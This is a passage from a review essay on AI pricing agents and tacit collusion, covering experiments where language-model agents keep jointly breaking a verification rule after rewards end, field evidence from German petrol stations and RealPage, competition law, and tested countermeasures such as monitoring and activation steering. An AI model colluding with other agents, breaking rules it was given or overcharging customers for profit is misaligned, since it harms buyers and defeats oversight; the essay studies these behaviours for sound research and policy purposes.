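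Small committed minorities may be less powerful in markets than these results suggest, because holding out can lower an agent's profit. In the ordering game, if 20% of the others use the better practice, an agent that insists on it earns 0.6 on average, while one that keeps to the old practice earns 1.6. Operators who maximise profit would withdraw the insistent agent unless they expected the others to switch soon. The naming game also involves no conflict of interest, so it can't show how many sellers must cut their prices before a coordinated price collapses. A single seller may be enough, because undercutting is profitable even if nobody follows.

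### Continuing after the reward has gone

The best evidence of habit comes from a task that doesn't involve prices. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses an environment designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two language-model agents each decide whether a short program meets its specification. The agents then exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

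Under one rule, an agent may accept its partner's work only on the basis of a complete log of the tools the partner used. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so the agent is only permitted to reject. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the true quality of the work, and the work is usually correct. Accepting based on a short summary therefore breaks the rule but usually earns more than rejecting.

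Cahyono counts an episode, one full round of the task, as collusion when both agents accept. Collusion here means joint rule-breaking rather than holding up a price. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its complete history and restarted from it several times, making one change each time. Any difference between the restarts must come from that change or from randomness in the models' answers. The experiment covered 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the restart, in most cases over five episodes.

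| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

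Pairs that had never received a reward did not accept each other's work in any of the 150 episodes per model. The reward was therefore needed to start the pattern but not to keep it going. Even when told at the start of every episode that the reward had ended, two of the models carried on almost exactly as before.

Once the rewards stopped, agents lost no points by continuing the pattern, but their instructions still told them to follow the rule. Having nothing to lose also doesn't easily explain why most agents accepted work under the penalty. The penalty was as large as the reward, so an agent broke even whether it accepted or rejected correct work, but accepting faulty work left it 20 points worse off than rejecting it. The penalty worked much better on GPT-6-Luna when a message named the violation, which suggests that this model had not worked out from its lower score what it was doing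 wrong.

Replacing one partner separates habit from the other explanations. After the reward stopped, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory. The reset agent followed the rule and never accepted its partner's work. The agent that kept its memory then had no rule-breaking partner to match and no retaliation to avoid, but it still accepted the reset agent's unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

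Habit here involves more than repeating the last action. In another test, agents whose records consisted mostly of rejections accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts after a new rule allowed them to rely on a summary. The behaviour also didn't extend to lying for a partner. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and none of the colluding agents lied. Cahyono suggests that the agents had come to believe that a summary is enough evidence, a belief that can remain after the reward and the partner that helped to form it are gone.

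### What the agents remember

Wiping both agents' memories ended the pattern in every saved history. Removing only part of the memory had very different effects on different models. With GPT-6-Luna, the pattern stopped completely without the record of past messages. The rate of mutual acceptance fell to 26% without the reasons given for past verdicts, but was still 66% without the private reflections. DeepSeek's rate stayed at 99% or above whichever part was missing. Gemini's rate fell to 45% without the messages and changed little otherwise.

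A small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that memories of rewarded episodes sustained collusion after the reward stopped. Agents that could remember only their last two episodes never colluded again. Agents that could remember five colluded at first, but stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with the full record colluded in 72% of the first five episodes and 72% of the next five. At least in this model, unrewarded episodes alone didn't sustain the pattern, even though the agents had colluded in many of them.

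Language-model sellers usually keep a similar record, such as the files of plans and insights in Fish and colleagues' experiments. A seller could keep avoiding price wars because it once wrote a note to do so, even after the circumstances that prompted the note have changed. But Cahyono's agents kept complete transcripts, and summarised notes might preserve a habit better or worse than full transcripts do.

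The rates in the table may also overstate how persistent these patterns are. They come only from pairs that started to collude within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that took longer might stop more easily. When Cahyono repeated the experiment with database searches and five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents again kept colluding after the reward ended silently, but with the notice, both agents accepted in only one of 25 episodes.

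The pattern ended quickly once agents could follow the rule. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that agents could send complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work. Across the three models, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The remedy suited this task because an impossible rule had caused the problem. High prices usually have no such cause, since sellers coordinate on them because doing so earns them more.

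### Leaving the system altogether

So far, leaving has meant doing something different in the same market, but an agent can also stop taking part. Darius and colleagues list this as a systemic risk, though they worry that agents will leave, not that they will be unable to. Some agents may come to distrust the rest and log off or shut down, which makes the system less useful and can make it collapse. In their welfare scenario, the software that represents citizens withdraws from a benefits system it no longer trusts.

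The ordering game shows how such an exit could spread. Suppose all the agents use the old practice, and any agent can earn 1 by leaving to do business elsewhere. An agent that stays earns 2 multiplied by the share of the others that are still there. While everyone stays, each agent earns 2 and would lose by leaving. If more than half of the others leave, staying earns less than 1, so the rest leave too. The old practice then ends, but each agent earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned if all of them had moved to the better practice together.

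Darius and colleagues treat bad patterns that persist as a separate problem. One example, which they call normative lock-in, occurs when shared standards of judgement harden early and the system then filters out evidence against them. In the welfare scenario, one office's software labels a citizen high-risk, and software in other offices treats the label as a fact. Agreement between the offices then looks like confirmation, although they are all repeating the same judgement.

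The operator usually decides whether an agent leaves. Darius and colleagues explain that public authorities may defend an automated system that causes harm because admitting a failure damages their reputation and can lead to audits, retraining, suspended work and the cost of a replacement. A firm could face all of these consequences and lose profit as well. If both lamp shops charge 17, each earns 91 a round. If one withdraws its agent and the market returns to the competitive price, each earns 75, or 18% less, and the customers benefit.

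The firm may not even know there is anything to withdraw. Its accounts show a pricing agent earning good margins, whether the agent has learned what customers will pay or has settled into coordination with a rival. The firm has much more reason to investigate when the pattern hurts its own profit, as with the sellers stuck at 3.00. Operators are therefore likely to remove patterns that reduce their profit and leave in place those that cost customers money.

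### Whether cheating and updates end such patterns

Whether cheating threatens a coordinated pattern depends on what holds the pattern in place. It is a real threat to a high price held up by punishment, and it can happen often, as the 14 broken agreements in the July vending-machine games show. It doesn't threaten a pattern held in place by mismatch, where an agent that departs alone earns nothing. When habit sustains the pattern, the agent may never look for a profitable departure, but firms replace their models every few months, and a rival with better software could find it.

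The evidence is mixed on whether coordination survives when agents are replaced. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs lost most of their coordination when paired with new partners, but could rebuild much of it if they kept learning. Cahyono found something similar with language models when the reward continued. The table shows how many pairs had colluded at least twice within five episodes of the replacement.

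| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, the remaining agent made the pattern return much sooner. It was already accepting its partner's work, so the pair colluded as soon as the newcomer learned from the reward to do the same. The pattern still returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model.

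Prices may respond differently. In a small pilot, Cahyono used GPT-6-Luna in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues and counted a round as collusive when both prices were between about 1.70 and 2.32. Three of five markets reached that state, and each was then run for ten more rounds. When both sellers stayed, all 30 rounds were collusive. When Cahyono replaced one seller, only 9 of 30 were. Prices didn't become competitive, though, because the new sellers opened close to the highest price that buyers would accept, which was above the monopoly price. Three markets are very little evidence, but they do show that an update can break up a pattern without helping customers.

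Even if every update ended coordination, the effect would depend on how quickly the sellers could rebuild it. In some of the experiments with language models, prices settled within 30 rounds. If sellers got new models every three months and needed 30 rounds to coordinate again, customers would get a little over a day of competition per quarter with hourly price changes, and about a month with daily changes. With weekly changes, the next update would arrive before coordination returned.

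An update may not remove the pattern, because a firm can change the model and keep the agent's memory. *Sticky Collusion* did not test whether a new model with the old agent's memory would continue the pattern. All its replacement agents started with an empty memory, including those that ran on a different model. But memory carried the pattern in all three models, so it would be unwise to rely on an update alone.

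A single update can also change many agents at once. If more than 40% of the agents in the ordering game run on the same model, an update that moves them to the better practice is enough to make the rest switch too. The model's supplier could just as easily move them to a worse practice or a high price.

Retraining can strengthen a coordinated pattern. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that rely on the same language model, which has some built-in leaning toward high prices that changes as the developer retrains it. The long-run outcome depends on how closely the model's recommendations follow this leaning. Below a critical level, only competitive pricing survives. Above it, the market has two stable outcomes, and its starting point determines which one it reaches.

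In the lamp market, if both shops' prices closely follow the shared leaning, a shop that charges 20 usually faces a rival that also charges 20, and it earns 100. A shop that charges 15 usually faces a rival charging 15, and it earns 75. Training on these sales records would favour the high price. If the recommendations are so random that the rival charges 15 half of the time regardless of the shop's own price, charging 20 earns 50 on average and charging 15 earns 100, so training would favour the low price. Firms generally want software to give consistent, reproducible answers, and Cao and Hu find that configuring a model this way can push the market past the critical level.

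## Why customers, new rivals and authorities find it hard to undo

If the agents don't abandon a coordinated price themselves, outsiders might end it. Customers can buy elsewhere, a new firm can charge less, and an authority can order the sellers to stop. Most simulations leave out all three, so this section begins with two real markets.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol retailing in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public office, which passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. The researchers therefore had detailed price records but didn't know which stations used the software.

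They inferred this from how each station set its prices, using a method that two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in a shorter article with the same title. For each station, they found the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the reaction to crude oil prices and the reaction to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this standard, most of them with changes in the summer of 2017.

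The researchers found that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15%. They based this estimate on how many of a brand's stations had adopted it, which should depend more on the brand's headquarters than on any one station manager. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways.

In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. An earlier working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reported a 38% rise when both of two local stations adopted it and no change when only one did. Hammond and colleagues cite a figure of 28%, which comes from a still earlier version. Adopters without a local competitor saw no significant change. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have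 helped those stations too.

The working paper adds that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. By then, stations had become more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase. This fits the theory of self-enforcing high prices.

This is the best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition without a known agreement. Software suppliers said most customers let the programs run without human intervention, so the evidence concerns autonomous pricing, though by an older kind of software than language models. But the researchers couldn't see what the programs had learned or whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program. If the stations had, the supplier might have been coordinating their prices.

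### Rents set with RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied private data on leases, renewals and expected occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. The department also alleged that built-in "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

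The two sides reached a settlement in November 2025. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. The company may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

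A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina is still pursuing its own case, according to the local station WSOC-TV. A Tennessee court has also approved settlements with RealPage and landlords, ending a separate group of lawsuits by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several attorneys general can still seek fines (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

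No court has decided whether the software raised rents unlawfully. Even if every allegation were true, we would learn little about independent agents from the case, because it concerns landlords who chose to join a shared system, gave it private data and could refuse its recommendations. Two shops whose agents read each other's posted prices don't need a shared supplier or private data to coordinate prices, so a settlement like this one would hardly affect them.

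The case shows how slowly the law can work. The renters' settlement covers leases going back to October 2018, but the first lawsuits came in late 2022 and the federal restrictions three years later. Those restrictions may change little for landlords. The law firm Taft told them in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

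### What customers can do

A customer normally escapes a high price by going to a cheaper seller. If both lamp shops charge 20, the customer can only pay or go without. Some customers do go without, but the shops still earn the most at 20.

A boycott would need many customers to act together, and each has little reason to organise one. In German areas with two petrol stations, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre where both adopted the software. That adds about €2 to the price of a 50-litre tank, which hardly justifies driving to the next town. Customers may not realise they are overpaying, because they have no competitive price to compare with.

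AI shopping agents might seem to solve this problem, since they can check every seller at almost no cost. Suppose they make lamp buyers more sensitive to price differences. A shop now sells 30 lamps, minus 4 for every unit of its own price, plus 3 for every unit of its rival's. (The original figures were 3 and 2.)

| | Original buyers | Buyers with shopping agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 15 | 14 |
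| Each shop's profit at that price | 75 | 64 |
| Monopoly price | 20 | 20 |
| Each shop's profit at that price | 100 | 100 |
| Profit from cutting to 17 while the rival charges 20 | 133 | 154 |
| Discount factor needed to sustain 20 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Agents that compare prices for buyers save them money when shops compete, but make little difference when shops coordinate. With these agents, a shop that undercuts the others gains more customers, but the price war that follows also costs it more, so its incentive to undercut barely changes. The monopoly price stays the same because better comparison doesn't help when there is nothing cheaper to find.

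Shopping agents could do more by buying together. If they pooled ten rounds of orders into one contract for the cheapest shop, a shop that undercut its rival would win ten rounds of business before the rival could respond. A discount factor of 0.9 per round compounds to about 0.35 over ten rounds, well below the 0.60 needed to sustain the high price. But someone would have to organise the pool, and a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to do so.

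### When sellers learn what a shopping agent prefers

A shopping agent can also create new ways to overcharge its user. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can specify their preferences completely, so an agent's choices will differ somewhat from what its user would have chosen. In a large market, these mistakes have little effect on prices if they are independent and average out to zero. They don't average out if many agents share a bias toward certain marketplaces or if someone else can manipulate their choices.

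For example, suppose buyers' agents all run on the same model, which treats any lamp described as "studio quality" as though it were 2 cheaper. Shop A's pricing agent, which also writes its product descriptions, tries the phrase and finds that it increases sales. With shop B still charging 15, A now earns the most by charging 16, and its profit rises from 75 to 108. B's profit drops to 65, so B has good reason to copy the phrase.

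Once both shops use it, the competitive price is 15.5 and each shop earns about 91. They would earn as much if both charged 17 in the original market, but there each would have to resist undercutting the other. Buyers pay slightly more per lamp and end up with more lamps than they would have chosen themselves. A competition authority would find no collusion because the shops are not colluding.

Biased agents don't always leave buyers worse off. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical models in which an agent's biased choices push sellers to lower their prices, sometimes by enough to outweigh the cost of its mistakes. The effect depends on the bias and who can influence it, so an agent that a marketplace provides for free deserves more suspicion than one the buyer pays for.

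### When a new seller would bring the price down

High profits should attract new sellers, but a new seller doesn't have to charge less. Suppose the lamps are identical and the sellers together earn 200 a round at the monopoly price. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning 200 every round forever is worth 2,000 today, which the sellers share equally.

| Sellers | What the high price is worth to each | Discount factor needed to sustain it |
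|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 667 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 182 | 0.91 |

If it costs 450 to open a shop, a third and a fourth seller will enter and match the price of 20. A fifth would earn only 400, so it stays out. Customers still pay 20, and much of the extra profit is spent opening more shops than the market needs.

The high price becomes unsustainable only when an eleventh seller enters. To recover its costs, that seller would have to undercut the others and take the whole market for one round, which brings in at most 200. In this example, entry therefore breaks the price only if opening a shop costs less than the whole market earns in one round. If rivals' software matches a price cut within an hour, that round lasts only an hour, and even an online shop that is very cheap to open might not recover its costs.

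Fast price matching also makes it harder for a new shop to win customers. A new shop has no reputation, so its best way to attract them is a lower price, but that advantage disappears as soon as the older shops match it. A credible threat to return to the competitive price may be enough to discourage entry, even if the older shops never sell at a loss. That generally isn't unlawful predatory pricing, which in the United States requires prices below cost.

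The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that any number of sufficiently patient sellers can coordinate. In simulations, coordination often became harder as the number of sellers grew. A newcomer with lower costs is also a bigger threat. If it pays 6 per lamp instead of 10, it can make a profit charging just under 10, a price the older shops can't match without a loss.

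The petrol study gives another reason for optimism, because margins didn't rise in small markets where at least one station hadn't adopted the software. A newcomer that sets its prices differently might therefore protect customers even if it is no cheaper to run. But it would have to resist buying the same software, and its neighbours' margins would give it a strong reason to buy.

### How a supplier or a standard becomes hard to replace

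The software itself can become hard to replace. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied competition between products with network effects. Suppose shops choose one at a time, in random order, between two suppliers of pricing software, A and B. Half prefer A by 6 points and half prefer B by 6. Each customer a supplier already has makes its software worth 1 point more to the next shop, because the software learns from that customer's data.

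At first, every shop picks its favourite. But once A is 7 customers ahead, even shops that prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. The same happens if B gets 7 ahead. The lead changes at random until one supplier is 7 ahead, which takes 49 shops on average. The suppliers were equally good, so the winner depends only on the order in which shops arrived. Economists call this path dependence.

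The worse product can also win. Suppose A is worth 10 points to a shop plus 1 for each existing customer, while B is worth 4 plus 3 for each. The first shop chooses A, and so does every shop after it. The twentieth shop gets 29 points from A, but it would have got 61 from B if the first 19 had chosen B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that such mistakes are rare, because the owner of the better product can see the opportunity and pay the first customers to join. B's owner could do this if it had the money and shops believed that others would follow. The argument is less reassuring for pricing software, because its customers are the sellers, and the product that is better for them may be the one that raises prices most.

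In its case against RealPage, the Justice Department alleged that the company's large pool of private data prevented other software makers from competing unless they made similar deals with landlords. The settlement's limits on private data are partly meant to give those rivals a fair chance.

A marketplace benefits from a similar effect, since sellers attract buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. If most shopping agents search only one marketplace, they will miss a cheaper shop elsewhere. Communication standards for agents can also become entrenched, for the same reason as the old practice in the ordering game.

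Open standards are a partial remedy because they make it easier for a firm to replace its supplier. In a March 2026 paper discussed by the law firm Lewis Silkin, four British regulators encourage businesses to support MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. But if these protocols let sellers read each other's prices instantly, they could also make coordination easier. Germany's fuel-price reporting involves the same trade-off. The government introduced it partly because of concerns about tacit collusion, but it gave pricing software an almost perfect view of rivals' prices.

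### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Both require some contact or common understanding. A firm that observes its rival's price and decides for itself what to charge breaks neither rule, even if both firms end up charging the monopoly price.

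The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court couldn't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals would respond, because any rational firm takes that into account. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high without talking to each other have still chosen to do so, and that the law could punish them for it. Courts have largely followed Turner, which makes such pricing hard for authorities to undo.

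Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, applies the European and British rules to four ways agents might coordinate. The table illustrates each one with the lamp shops.

| What happens | Does the law reach it? |
|---|---|
| The owners agree on a price and use agents to enforce it | Yes |
| Both shops let the same supplier's software set their prices | Usually, if they understand what it does |
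| Each owner separately tells its agent to track and respond to the other's prices | Probably not |
| The agents learn to coordinate although nobody told them to | Uncertain, but more likely if they exchanged messages |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has already dealt with a case of the simplest kind. In 2016 it found that two sellers of posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the deal.

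The leading European case on shared software is *Eturas*, also from 2016. A Lithuanian booking system had capped the discounts travel agents could offer through it. The EU's highest court held that a travel agent could be liable if it knew about the cap and didn't publicly distance itself from it. Cases without such knowledge are harder, and the CMA acknowledged in 2021 that it was unclear whether authorities could object to shared software or self-taught coordination if the firms had no direct contact or common understanding.

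These rules are strictest with sellers who talk to each other, who aren't necessarily the ones who cost buyers the most. In the experiments, one vending-machine model immediately broke the agreed $2.15 price floor. If people had made that agreement, it would still have been illegal, because US law prohibits the agreement whether or not anyone keeps it. The owners of the Q-learning programs that kept most of the monopoly profit would probably not be liable, because the programs exchanged no messages.

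### Who answers for the agent

An AI agent can't be fined, so someone else has to be responsible for what it does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's control. A firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by saying that software chose the price.

Comparing an agent to an employee helps only if the practice itself is illegal. If a shop's agent emails a rival's agent and agrees on a price floor, the comparison works fairly well. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks courts could hold companies responsible for failing to install safeguards against such contact, which would be new but compatible with existing case law. But if the agent only watches prices and learns from them, it does nothing that would be illegal for an employee.

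Responsibility may also be divided. One company develops the model, another builds the pricing agent, and the shop tells it to maximise profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the problem of many hands. The shop is the obvious defendant because it charges the price and keeps the profit, but it may know the least about why its agent behaves as it does. Lewis Silkin expects contracts to assign much of the responsibility by specifying who pays when an agent does something nobody told it to do.

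### New laws and guidance

AB 325, an amendment to California's competition law, took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy or to coerce another business into adopting the price it recommends.

The law also makes it easier to bring a case. In federal court, a claim based only on parallel prices normally fails at the start. Under AB 325, a plaintiff has to show that a conspiracy is plausible, but doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent action. The definition may be broad enough to cover two shops that feed each other's public prices into the same language model. But the shops would break the law only if they conspired or coerced someone, so it doesn't cover tacit coordination.

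New York went further, but only for housing. Its law restricts software that recommends rents, lease terms or occupancy levels to landlords. According to Multifamily Dive (2026), New York was the first state to adopt such a ban, which took effect in December 2025. RealPage sued, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech by banning advice (Perlman, 2026, *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*).

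A federal judge has temporarily blocked part of New York's rent software law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win its free speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

The dispute may matter less for autonomous agents than for RealPage. A rent recommendation to a landlord is arguably advice, but an agent that changes the price itself isn't advising anyone, so a state might find it easier to regulate. Disclosure rules have done better in court. Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to a separate New York law, which makes merchants tell customers when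 an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Customers can learn from this disclosure how a shop arrived at a price, but the law doesn't lower the price.

Britain has relied on guidance so far. The CMA published advice for businesses that use agents on 9 March 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin warns that the regulator could back this up with fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The four regulators' paper of 31 March warns that language-model agents have settled on high prices in simulated markets. But the paper isn't official policy, and Lewis Silkin complains that it proposes little beyond more research and discussion.

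The EU's AI Act gives authorities limited help. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that prices lamps is unlikely to count as high-risk, since retail pricing isn't on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, a European authority that suspects coordination between pricing agents would have to rely on ordinary competition law.

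### Whether the law should reach tacit coordination

Supporters of wider liability argue that buyers lose the same amount whether or not the sellers exchanged messages. They also think software has weakened Turner's objection, because a program's pricing rule is in its code, where an authority can find it, rather than only in people's heads. Clark and Ershov describe proposals to prohibit certain pricing rules. A court could then order a firm to remove a prohibited rule without telling it to ignore its rivals altogether.

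This works best for programs that people write by hand. A Q-learning program's rule is spread over thousands of table entries, though an authority could still test how the program responds to each situation. With a language model, the code may contain no pricing rule, and its only instruction may be to maximise profit.

Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered other changes in 2018. If evidence of harm emerged, the law could make a firm already caught in prohibited conduct prove that its algorithm hadn't contributed. It could also extend liability to the outside experts who supplied the software. Extending liability seems especially useful where many sellers share one supplier, because the supplier can see a pattern that no single seller can.

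The main argument against wider liability is that competitive sellers also respond to one another. Suppose the cost of a lamp rises from 10 to 14 and the competitive price rises from 15 to 18. Both shops may change their prices on the same day. An authority that saw only the prices would see two rivals raise them by 20% at the same time.

Price cuts are even harder to judge, because shop B may match shop A's cut either to punish A or just to keep its own customers. Shell has had a price-matching policy in Germany since 2015, well before the new software spread. If matching a cut could lead to a fine, B might keep its old price, and its customers would pay more. But if B is always allowed to match immediately, A has little reason to cut its price.

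A general ban on high parallel prices would therefore be risky, because authorities would need reliable information about costs and would still make mistakes. Rules against sharing private data or coordinating through a common supplier are easier to apply, and the RealPage case suggests that they can at least force a settlement. But they do not cover agents that coordinate using only public prices.

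One compromise would be to hold a firm liable only if it knew that its agent was coordinating and kept using it. This would protect a shop that had only matched a rival's price. It would also give firms a reason not to examine a profitable agent closely, unless the law required them to test it.

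## Measures tested against harmful coordination

Competition law mostly takes effect after prices have been high for some time, and it may not apply if the sellers' agents never exchanged a message. Researchers have therefore tested ways to stop agents from coordinating or to break up coordination that has already begun.

Garra compared three measures in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1: a warning that the market was being monitored, a hidden penalty that reduced the sellers' profits when prices stayed high, and a third seller that chose its prices at random around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The table shows the results for the instruction not to undermine profitability, which had produced the higher prices in the original experiment. The index here uses prices instead of profits.

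| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | −0.37 | 0 |

These figures are rough because they come from seven runs per measure and a single model. Under the other instruction, prices were already slightly below the competitive level, and neither the warning nor the penalty changed that.

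### Instructions and models

A warning takes almost no effort to add, but it left most of Garra's markets above the competitive price. A plain prohibition can have worse results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested several wordings on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market, with 20 runs of 300 rounds for each.

| What the researchers changed | Average price | Profit gain index |
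|---|---|---|
| Nothing (maximise profit) | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Added that behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Added an instruction to avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Also added Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted the model's internal activity | 1.49 | 0.01 |

Given the definition of a cartel, the sellers raised their prices above the monopoly level and lost so many buyers that they earned little more than competitive profits. Both they and their buyers did worse than under the plain instruction to maximise profit. Judged by profits alone, the definition would wrongly appear to have solved the problem.

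The researchers think the extra text made this small model reason less well. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same prohibitions, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But to obey, a seller still has to work out what it would charge without colluding, and the sellers in this market don't know the demand formula.

The adjustment in the last row worked much better than any wording. The researchers replayed the market from many points and found the 50 moments that most raised the sellers' later profits and the 50 that most lowered them. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two sets and used that difference to push the model towards competition as it wrote. The method also worked with three sellers, other price scales and a different family of models. It worked less well when only some of the sellers received it.

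A firm would have little reason to install such an adjustment, since it lowers profits. The firm could even reverse the adjustment, which raised the profit gain index to 0.78, the highest in any of the paper's experiments.

### Penalties that grow with the overcharge

Garra's hidden penalty comes from a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine has no effect on it because the members owe the same amount whether they overcharge by a little or a lot.

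In each round, Garra's software sets a probability of detection that rises with the average price. It adds the seller's latest overcharge to a running total and deducts the probability times that total from the seller's profit. If the probability is 10% and the total is 50, the seller loses 5. The sellers saw only the reduced profit, and their written plans show no clear sign that they suspected a penalty. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty was taking about 5% of their profit, and prices were about 2% above the competitive level.

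However, an authority has to know the competitive price to calculate an overcharge. Garra could compute that price from the demand formula, but a real authority would have to estimate it, and an estimate that was too low would penalise normal margins.

The certification paper also tried fines, set by another copy of the language model acting as a "warden". They barely changed the price, which was 1.64 instead of 1.67. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, while the sellers had been earning about 23% more than under competition. Garra's penalty was also small by the end, but it would have grown if the sellers had raised their prices again.

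### Published rules with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* tested a fuller set of institutions in the market of Lin and colleagues, where two firms choose how much of two products to sell and tend to take one product each. The enforced version works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the software publishes the rules, including the possible sanctions and how a firm can recover from them.
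2. In each round, both firms read a notice with their own status and their rival's, then choose their quantities.
3. A monitoring program looks for four warning signs. These are simultaneous changes in output, outputs that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
4. A second program can then issue a warning, a fine or a suspension. It may take only the steps that the published rules allow, and it records each one in a permanent log. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
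5. A firm that corrects its behaviour for two rounds earns a credit that reduces its fines, and it can return to good standing.

The recovery rules use a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares. With two firms, it is 0.5 if they split the sales equally and 1 if one firm has them all. A firm can recover only if the measure is 0.65 or less, which means the larger seller of a product can have at most about 77% of its sales.

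The study compared this version with two others, one with no governance and one with written rules alone. The written rules prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and included a warning that the firms might be monitored. Each version had 90 runs across three models and the three possible pairings of different models. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than under competition.

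| | No governance | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Written rules made almost no difference on average. They seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast, whose grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six combinations of models.

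The institution seems to have worked largely by correcting firms repeatedly, as they didn't simply obey to avoid sanctions. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had no sanctions.

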